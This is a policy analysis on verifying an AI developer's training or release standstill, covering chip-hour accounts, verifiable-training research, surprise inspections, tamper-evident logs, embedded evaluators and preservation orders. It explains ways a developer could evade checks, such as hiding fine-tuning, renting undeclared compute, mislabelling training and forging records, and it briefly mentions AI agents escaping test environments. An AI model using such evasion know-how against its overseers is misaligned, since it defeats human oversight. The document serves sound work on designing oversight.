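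A standstill on internal use requires different records, since staff and agents can do a lot with a model running on a few chips. Access logs matter most, and the developer's code history is a useful cross-check. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. If such a company stopped using all its models, the volume of new code would drop almost at once. But if it only had to stop using the newest one, staff would switch to the previous model and the volume might barely change, so the code history would need to record which model wrote each change.

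### A chip-hour account

An inspector can also add up all the computing work that a site could have done and subtract the work that the records explain. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and has promised not to train its newest model for 14 days. The account might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days | 3,360,000 |
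| Answering customers' requests | 1,850,000 |
| Permitted research and evaluations | 900,000 |
| Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour | 200,000 |
| Logged repairs and idle time | 250,000 |
| Total explained | 3,200,000 |
| Unexplained | 160,000 |

Monitoring needs its own entry because it can take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors.

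The unexplained part is 4.8% of the total, equivalent to 476 chips running for the whole two weeks or to all 10,000 running for 16 hours. To judge how much training that could buy, the inspector converts it into arithmetic operations:

1. 160,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds = 5.76 × 10⁸ chip-seconds.
2. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, of which a training job might usefully get 4 × 10¹⁴.
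3. 5.76 × 10⁸ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The unexplained computing is about 2% of that, far too little to train a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours in its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That is about 17 times the unexplained computing.

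Further training of an existing model is much cheaper. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, or about 147,000 chip-hours, so a developer could fit work on that scale into the 160,000 unexplained chip-hours.

A gap of this size may also have an innocent cause, such as chips failing and restarting or staff forgetting to label jobs. If compliant sites typically leave 3% to 6% of their chip-hours unexplained, an inspector can't tell from a 4.8% gap whether a site broke the standstill. A secret run as large as V3's would take up 83% of the site's capacity, so the developer would have to falsify the entries for most of the site's work to hide it. Inspectors can therefore catch large training runs by checking chip-hour accounts, but they can easily miss fine-tuning.

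The problem grows with the size of the site. With 100,000 chips, the number OpenAI reported for Astra, the same 4.8% over two weeks would be 1.6 million chip-hours, more than half of V3's final run. The inspector can narrow the gap by reading the chips' counters. If these show that 140,000 of the 160,000 hours were idle, only 20,000 remain unexplained.

The account also covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its own cost estimate, a developer could rent 160,000 chip-hours elsewhere for $320,000. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford this, and the rental would not appear in the declared site's records. The commitment should oblige the developer to declare every cloud account, including those of its subsidiaries, and the inspector should ask the finance department for records of all payments to computing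 companies.

### Testing whether the records are true

A developer could also hide forbidden training under a false label, such as "customer requests". An inspector might be able to recognise pre-training from how the chips behave, because thousands of them work in step and constantly exchange data, and power use rises and falls with them. RL is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time writing answers to practice tasks, which looks much like serving customers.

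Researchers have worked on several ways to test such labels. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes one for customer requests. An inspector reruns a sample of logged requests on a trusted copy of the declared model, using the same random choices, and compares the answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a few words may change even if the developer is honest, but a different model changes many more. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 *tokens* (words or parts of words). Rerunning 1% of requests adds about 1% to the computation. A match shows that the declared model would have given that answer, which makes it hard to pass off RL on another model as customer traffic, but it doesn't show that the answer went to a customer.

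An inspector can check training jobs in a similar way. The developer saves regular checkpoints, the training data in order and the random seeds, and gives the inspector hashes of them as the run proceeds. The inspector picks stretches between checkpoints at random, repeats the training and sees whether the results match. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of its computing, plus a lot of storage. But rounding differences add up over many steps, and a check loose enough to allow for them can also accept some forged records. Researchers including some inventors of *proof-of-learning*, an early version of this method, later showed that a cheater could produce convincing false records with little computing.

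In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed the rounding problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their method calculates at higher precision than the model needs and records how it rounded borderline cases, so a second computer can round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million weights, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, more than 5,000 times as many.

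A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. This would suit companies worried about their secrets, but it is far too slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights, though checking the proof took 130 milliseconds.

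These proofs can verify the work that a developer declares, but they can't show that nothing else ran. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* addresses that gap by proposing that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. An inspector would later collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for each one. The authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large unregistered cluster.

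Random snapshots could find the run that the chip-hour account missed. If 476 of the 10,000 chips had spent the whole two weeks on forbidden training, a sample of 62 chips would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A sample of 62 would also be enough if all the chips had trained for 16 hours, provided that each took its snapshot at a different random moment. But the scheme needs tamper-resistant software on the chips, and inspectors need access to the data centre or a secure way to collect the snapshots. A regulator with a three-week review can't set this up after the review starts.

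### Whether training is easier to hide than missiles

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, proposed that leading developers should be able to slow down or pause together if others did the same, but warned that a pause would be hard to verify. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", it said, as quoted in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It added that the inputs to training have many other uses, and that a developer that secretly carried on while others paused might take the lead. It also noted that earlier arms-control treaties took decades to develop their inspection methods and the trust behind them.

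Fudan University agrees that a standstill would be difficult to verify. It argues that companies can train in private data centres and can claim to have slowed down while they keep improving models internally. It also points out that there are no agreed verification standards and no independent body to apply them. But it suspects Anthropic's motives, because the company filed confidentially to sell shares three days before publishing the proposal.

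Researchers who work on verification are more hopeful. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways, and that a cheat would have to defeat all six. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But they acknowledged that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to break them, so their findings don't help a regulator who has to check a standstill this month.

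I think Anthropic is right about small runs and about states that want to deceive each other, but the comparison with missile silos is too pessimistic for a review of one company. A treaty inspector has to search a whole country, whereas a regulator checking a standstill knows the developer's name and its main computing suppliers, and can ask where the chips are. A run on 100,000 chips needs a power supply like a city's, and many engineers know about it. The regulator can't see from outside which job the chips are doing, a problem that doesn't arise with a missile silo because it has only one purpose.

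### What chip-hours no longer measure

Limits on computing work as a safeguard only if a powerful model needs a lot of computing. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would often have been wrong.

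Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares only the models that needed the least computing at each level of ability and estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. This is a better guide to how little computing a developer needs to match an existing model. At the top of that range, the 2.3 × 10²³ unexplained operations would achieve about as much as 1.4 × 10²⁵ had a year earlier, which is above the AI Act's threshold.

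Computing still matters, partly because researchers need it to discover better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on chips also speeds up algorithmic progress. They concluded that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to computing, so slower growth in computing would slow AI progress. Kaplan likewise called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A standstill that banned only large training runs would let the developer use its chips for small experiments and apply the results to the next large run, so the commitment should also cap chip-hours for research.

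This matters more the longer the standstill lasts. At Epoch's rate, two weeks of progress reduces the computing needed for a given result by about 7%, too little to justify complicating a short commitment. Six months of progress reduces it by more than half. A regulator that bans training runs above a set number of operations for that long should lower the limit over time. Otherwise, by the end, the developer could stay under the limit and train a model that would have exceeded it at the start.

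## Unannounced visits and continuous access

Inspections of a developer's job records and access logs are more useful when the developer can't predict them, because a developer that knows when inspectors will look can make sure it is keeping its promise at that moment.

### What surprise adds

How much advance notice of an inspection helps a developer hide a breach depends on how quickly it can remove the evidence. An engineer can stop a forbidden training job in seconds, but the job scheduler's records will still show that it ran. Deleting the checkpoints and editing those records without leaving a gap would take hours and probably several people. Agreeing on a story with everyone who knew about the job might take days. A week's notice may be enough time to do all of this, but an inspector who arrives unannounced should find the records intact and perhaps the job still running.

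Unannounced visits also deter violations on days when no inspector comes, because the developer knows one could. A company that cared only about money would break a commitment whenever the gain was larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. To deter it, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain if that chance is 10%, but only a little over one and a half times the gain if it is 65%.

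But the threat of a visit has to be real before the commitment ends. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that the agency had not managed to inspect drug factories every two years. "At some point, we will come", she said, according to the professional society RAPS. That may worry a manufacturer that expects to operate for decades, but not a developer with a three-week hold. A commitment should therefore set a minimum rate of visits.

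*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### A visit, step by step

For an office in the United States, a foreign regulator will usually need the developer's consent, so the two sides should agree on the procedure when they write the commitment. It could work like this:

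1. The regulator signs an authorisation that cites the law or the clause allowing the visit and names the inspectors and the sites.
2. The lead inspector writes down the scope, meaning the questions, systems and dates that the visit covers, and seals it. The team opens it in front of the developer on arrival. The developer can then see that the inspectors didn't change the subject after finding nothing, and few people could have leaked the subject beforehand.
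3. A small team arrives, for example a leader, a lawyer, two engineers who know job schedulers and cloud storage, and someone to keep the record. If a cloud company hosts the model, a colleague contacts it at the same time.
4. The developer's duty engineer, whom the commitment requires to be reachable at any hour, gives the team read access.
5. The inspectors spend the first hour securing evidence that could disappear, and leave interviews until later.
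6. Before leaving, both sides sign a list of what the inspectors saw, copied and asked for, with times, including anything the developer refused. The developer can add comments within two working days but can't change the list.

During the first hour, one inspector has the duty engineer switch off the automatic deletion of logs, then copies the logs and hashes the copy. Another makes an *image* (an exact copy at one moment) of the disks in the machines that run the job scheduler and control permissions. A third watches the engineer list every running job, with its owner and number of chips, then picks some at random and asks the owners to explain them. These tasks need different people because a job may end while somebody is copying a log.

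Inspectors never need to take the weights away, because they can hash them where they are stored, as on the first day of a release hold. They can read code and job descriptions on the developer's machines and put any copies on an encrypted drive that opens only with both sides' keys. If the developer's lawyers object to a document, it goes into a sealed envelope for a neutral person to rule on, and the visit continues. These precautions also protect the regulator, since a team carrying an unreleased model would be an obvious target for thieves.

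Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips to check the first line of the chip-hour account. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors should also look for undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking buildings for hidden rooms that could hold a second cluster.

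One visit may not be enough even when the host is willing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Both groups praised the access they eventually got. A regulator that stayed only one day would have left with incomplete data, possibly without knowing it.

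### Logging in without warning

Inspectors can get much of the benefit of a surprise visit remotely if the developer gives them read-only accounts on its job scheduler, access logs and permission settings that they can use at any time. A log-in takes minutes, while travelling from Brussels to San Francisco takes most of a day, so a regulator could easily check every day of a hold.

The developer will see each log-in and could learn from the inspectors' searches what they suspect, so the inspectors should download the whole log every time and search their own copy.

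A developer could also rewrite the log between log-ins, but a *hash chain* makes that detectable. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and once an hour the system sends the newest hash to the regulator. Changing or deleting an old entry changes every hash after it, so the log no longer matches the regulator's copies. The chain doesn't protect entries added since the last hash was sent, and it can't show events that the developer never logged. Inspectors might discover those only through a visit or a tip from staff.

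### How many visits it takes

Suppose a developer breaks a 42-day hold for seven days in a row. An inspector who visits on a random day has a one in six chance of arriving during the breach. If an inspector who is there during a breach recognises it 60% of the time, the chance of detecting it in one visit is 1/6 × 0.6 = 10%, and the chance of missing it in all of *n* visits on independent random days is 0.9ⁿ.

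| Check | Chance of catching the breach |
|---|---|
| One visit | 10% |
| Four visits | 34% |
| Ten visits | 65% |
| A log that nobody can alter, read once at the end, with the same 60% reliability | 60% |
| Four visits and the log | 74% |

Reading the log once is about as effective as nine visits, because the log covers all 42 days and a visit covers one. The log's advantage is larger for short breaches. If the developer breaks the hold for a single day, ten visits have only a 13% chance of catching it, while reading the log still has a 60% chance if the breach is equally visible in it. But reading the log only at the end may reveal a breach five weeks after it stopped. Reading it weekly takes six log-ins and shortens the delay to about a week at most.

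The 60% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of noticing the breach. If the developer has labelled forbidden training as customer requests, the tenth inspector may be fooled in the same way as the first. Suppose that 40% of breaches are so well hidden that no visit would reveal them, and that any visitor would recognise the rest. Four visits then have a 31% chance of success and ten have 50%, and the chance can never exceed 60%, however many visits there are. After a few clean visits, looking at a different kind of evidence is better than repeating the same visit.

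If the number of visits is fixed at four, the developer also knows after the fourth that no more are coming. The regulator can avoid this by drawing a random number every morning and visiting with a probability of one in ten. This takes about four visits on average over 42 days and catches the seven-day breach 35% of the time, and the developer can never rule out another visit.

### What other inspectorates have found

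The FDA has long inspected most American factories without warning, while giving foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). It began testing unannounced inspections abroad in 2014 and later paused the programme. In her book *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban reports that the share of inspections in India that ended in the most serious category of finding rose by almost 60% under the early pilot. The FDA didn't choose factories for surprise visits at random, so some of the increase may be due to which factories it visited.

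Congress ordered a new pilot in its spending bill for 2022 after lawmakers complained that giving foreign factories advance notice was unfair to American ones, RAPS reports. Inspections restarted in India that spring, but pandemic restrictions kept them on hold in China, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. Inspections in China began in July 2023. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries.

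These totals don't show whether the 94 surprise inspections in India found more problems than the 20 others. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* notes that foreign sites had more than twice as many serious deficiencies as American ones, even with advance notice. This suggests the foreign factories were worse, but it doesn't show how much the notice helped them hide problems. The delay in China is more directly relevant to AI, because a European inspector would also depend on the United States for entry to visit a developer in California.

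The strongest controlled comparison found no benefit from surprise. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to unannounced or announced accreditation visits. Nine surveyors, randomly divided into teams, checked 113 indicators and made 16,202 usable measurements. The failure rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in the hospitals visited unannounced, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so surprise is unlikely to have exposed many extra problems. This is probably because a hospital can't repair weak procedures or train its staff in the few weeks before a visit. The hospitals also weren't trying to conceal a deliberate breach.

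*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals. Among patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The difference was small, but it suggests that staff were more careful while inspectors were present and then went back to normal. Inspectors at an AI company should expect the same, and give more weight to records from the days before a visit than to what staff do during it.

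Surprise therefore seems to matter most for evidence that a company can change quickly. Permissions and running jobs can change in seconds, so inspectors should check them without warning. A developer can't easily move thousands of chips in a week, so a regulator could announce a visit to count them without losing much evidence.

### Iran's interim nuclear deal

Iran's nuclear programme is the most useful precedent for checking an interim promise over many months. In November 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed the Joint Plan of Action, under which Iran would freeze or reverse parts of its nuclear work for six months while they negotiated a final deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, began checking on January 20, 2014. The negotiators extended the plan twice before reaching a final deal in July 2015, and kept the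 plan's terms in force until the deal took effect in January 2016.

The IAEA had eight weeks to prepare and already had inspectors and cameras at the main plants. On the first day it confirmed, as a baseline, that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5% and held about 209 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to almost 20%, which is much closer to the level a weapon needs. Inspectors could then visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day to collect surveillance camera recordings, in addition to making regular and unannounced inspections. They also had controlled access to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

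The agency reported its measurements to governments every month. In April it reported that Iran had diluted half of the 20% gas, as the deal required, and in July that Iran had diluted or converted all of it. The six powers released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in eight instalments, some of which depended on the agency confirming the dilution. An AI regulator could copy this by allowing a few more partners to use a held model after each report that confirms compliance, which would give the developer a reason to help the inspectors work quickly.

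Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, estimated that the first six months would cost about €6 million. The agency's regular budget covered only about €500,000 of that, so it had to ask member states to contribute the rest voluntarily.

The daily checks didn't prevent disputes. In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, the IR-5, for the first time. A research institute in Washington called this a possible violation. Iran denied it, but stopped after the United States raised the issue. In the spring of 2015, Iran's stock of low-enriched gas was more than 1,000 kilograms above the limit of about 7,650, but the limit applied only at the end of each period. Iran brought the gas below the limit by June 30, though critics said that much of it had not reached the chemical form specified in the deal. A regulator that caps an AI developer's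 computing should require it to stay under the cap throughout the hold, because a temporary excess could otherwise lead to the same dispute.

The interim deal also left out some suspicious places, and inspectors can learn little about undeclared plants from daily access to declared ones. The IAEA had been asking since 2012 to visit Parchin, a military site where it suspected Iran had tested explosives for a weapon, but it did not obtain samples from there until September 2015.

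The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Inspectors can still find particles of enriched uranium on surfaces years later, whereas a finished training job leaves no physical trace once somebody deletes its files. A camera in an enrichment hall shows whether workers have connected more centrifuges, but one in a data centre can show only whether chips have been added or removed, not which job they are running. Detecting such changes to the chips is the main use *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes for data-centre cameras. AI work can also be spread out, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspections for hidden clusters become less useful as developers learn to train models across many small sites.

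A state that wanted IAEA-style certainty about chips could ask for much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to accept continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared clusters. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off and kept off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm this. These measures would be out of proportion for a short review of one company, since a shutdown would also stop customer services that the commitment doesn't restrict.

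### Evaluators who stay

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on September 12, 2026, he also committed Anthropic to admitting them immediately. They would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish "without editorial control". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

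Later that month the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it didn't specify how the reviews should work, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms. Reuters reported that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports.

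On October 15, Anthropic admitted six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they got company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and can publish without approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

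OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Their terms are narrower:

| Host | Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, permanent access | Models, safety practices, incidents | No prior approval; limited redactions |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Not settled in October | Not settled in October | Anthropic reserves approval of reports by firms new to it |
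| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redaction |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

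No assessor in OpenAI's programme gets access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with approved employees and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that outsiders need interviews to find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views and quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, who called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise".

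A regulator should worry most about the limits on what the evaluators can examine. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but points out that none of its four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI had been under a standstill in November, the evaluators in its offices would have had no instruction to look for a breach. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so a routine check of the job scheduler might fall outside it.

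*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a single system over a few weeks, mostly through an API. The next takes months and includes staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. Apollo's four months at OpenAI resemble that second level but cover fewer subjects. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to the third, which requires years of oversight and the authority to examine any area of concern. Only the fourth is designed to detect a company that is deceiving its auditors. According to the proposal, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A resident evaluator can therefore give a regulator good evidence about a cooperative developer, but the regulator should not rely on the evaluator alone to detect a dishonest one.

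### Presence and dependence

An evaluator who is in the building every day can be useful without being especially observant. If a resident has only a 10% chance of noticing a breach on any given day, the chance of noticing a seven-day breach is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, compared with 34% for four visits by inspectors who notice a breach 60% of the time. Residents also know what normal activity looks like, and an uneasy employee can talk to them in a corridor without filing a report.

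Reviewers with employee-level access may have too much to read, though. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because that access brings an employee's volume of documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell noted that this comparison works against the company, since banks get bigger teams and rotate the staff. His objection is strong if METR has to assess all of Anthropic's safety, but weaker for an interim commitment with twelve clauses, where two people with the right logs could do most of the work.

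The experience of bank examiners also shows that resident inspectors can grow too close to the organizations they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision. He found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks, and one person told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and normally limits each inspector to seven years at a site. An AI hold is far shorter than that, but the account Beim heard suggests that inspectors can become captured within weeks.

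METR and Redwood acknowledged a related pressure in their Hugging Face investigation. Reuters reports that they edited the emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI's comments, and that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced their drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, but that the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models. An unpaid evaluator can therefore still depend on those companies for access.

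Commercial ties add to the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's evaluation. The two companies already had a joint business group, for which Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on its models. An open letter from evaluators argues that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

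Sending evaluators home would remove these pressures but also end their daily presence on site. A regulator can keep resident evaluators and limit their dependence on the developer by dividing the work. The resident checks the agreed logs every day and must report any mismatch to the regulator within hours, while the regulator's own staff make the unannounced log-ins and visits. Residents know which systems hold the records, so they can give the regulator a map of them before a visit without learning its date. The commitment should also bar the developer from removing a resident before the hold ends without the regulator's agreement, because a resident whom the developer can dismiss at will has a reason to keep quiet.

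## Inspecting documents and interviewing staff

Evaluators working inside a company and inspectors arriving unannounced can read only the records that still exist. Companies routinely delete much of their internal writing. Chat programs may erase messages after a set number of days, and engineers clear out old logs to save storage. These deletions can destroy proof that a developer kept its promise, and they may also erase evidence of a broken promise without the developer having to change any settings.

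### Keeping the records

A *preservation order*, which EU officials call a retention order, obliges a company to keep records that a regulator may want later. A regulator should issue it before or with any request for documents, because the company learns from the request which records matter and may have weeks to answer. In January 2025 the European Commission sent X both on the same day, as part of an investigation of the software that chooses which posts users see. According to eucrim, X had until February 15 to hand over internal documents, but from January 17 it had to keep any documents about future changes to its algorithms.

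The Commission was slower with Grok. It first sent X questions covering the chatbot on September 19, 2025, IT-Online reports, but did not announce an order to keep the documents until January 8, 2026, after the outcry over sexualised images. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the order that day. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that it extended an earlier 2025 order to all internal documents and data relating to Grok, until the end of 2026. During the 111 days between the questions and the announcement, X may have been free to delete Grok records that the earlier order didn't cover.

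A regulator doesn't always need an open case to order a company to keep documents. The European Commission had not yet opened an investigation of Grok when it issued its order to X. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive. The investigation followed on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office's own retention power covers AI systems but does not expressly cover models, so the duty to keep records about a held model has to come from the developer's commitment.

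The European Commission's public list of enforcement actions, updated on November 6, 2026, includes the January 2025 order but not the Grok order, so Regnier's statement is the best public evidence of the Grok order's terms. The list also shows no preliminary findings on Grok, although the order expires on December 31. Because reviews often overrun, a duty to keep records should last until the regulator releases the company from it.

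An order for "all documents" is easy to write, but a list of record types makes it harder for the company to overlook something:

| Record | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Whether staff knew about the commitment, or discussed ways around it | Automatic deletion; private phones |
| Tickets (requests for work or access in a tracking program) | Who asked for chips or permissions, and who agreed | Staff edit or merge them |
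| Training-run register | Which runs the company planned, started and stopped | Nobody enters a run, or somebody renames it |
| Evaluation results | That a particular checkpoint existed on a particular date | Newer results overwrite older ones |
| Agent transcripts (records of an agent's messages and actions) | What agents did, and through whose account | The files are huge, so operators delete them early |

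The order should also cover contractors and cloud companies, and the developer should have to switch off automatic deletion centrally rather than leave it to employees. In a lawsuit brought by the games company Epic, a US judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide whether to save chats that would otherwise be deleted after 24 hours. He allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

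Preservation orders can also cover too much. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An inspector checking a release hold needs the time, account and model for each request, but rarely needs what the customer wrote.

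### The Commission's requests of 2026

The Commission first used its power to demand information from model developers in August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. The other concerned safety and security, and the Commission did not name its recipients.

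Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but that her officials were already in close dialogue with some other companies. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

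A developer could answer all of this fully and truthfully without showing that it had kept a particular model off its servers in a particular week. To check a hold, a regulator would do better to ask for the records themselves, which would leave lawyers much less to draft. For example, it could request "the scheduler's list of every job that used these files from March 1 to March 14, with the account, start time, end time and number of chips".

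The questions about agents that left their test environments are harder to date. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on October 14. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* summarises that article, reporting that the AI Office asked for information on security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models. Bloomberg also dates the questions about the break-ins to October, and reports that the Commission asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

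But according to ECO, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone out only on the previous Friday, November 6. They covered the number of incidents, which ones had happened in Europe and which models were involved. October's coverage may partly have described the August requests, since the subjects match, or the Commission may have sent more than one round. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen did not name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients until October 9, when she also mentioned binding requests to several Chinese companies.

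Hardwareluxx notes that the legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic is also unknown. This matters because a company that ignores a request risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission sends another, according to Euractiv. The two steps together could easily take longer than a three-week hold.

By December 4 both companies had replied, and a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were assessing the answers. That date was 100 days after the first reports of the August requests and four weeks after the questions Virkkunen described in Lisbon. The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were.

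### Reading the records together

Inspectors learn most from a company's records by comparing them. Lawyers usually review what the company writes for a regulator, while engineers write tickets and registers of training runs to get their work done. Engineers have a practical reason to be accurate, since a computing job fails if they request the wrong number of chips. When the two kinds of document disagree, the working document is usually the better lead, although chat messages also contain jokes and guesses.

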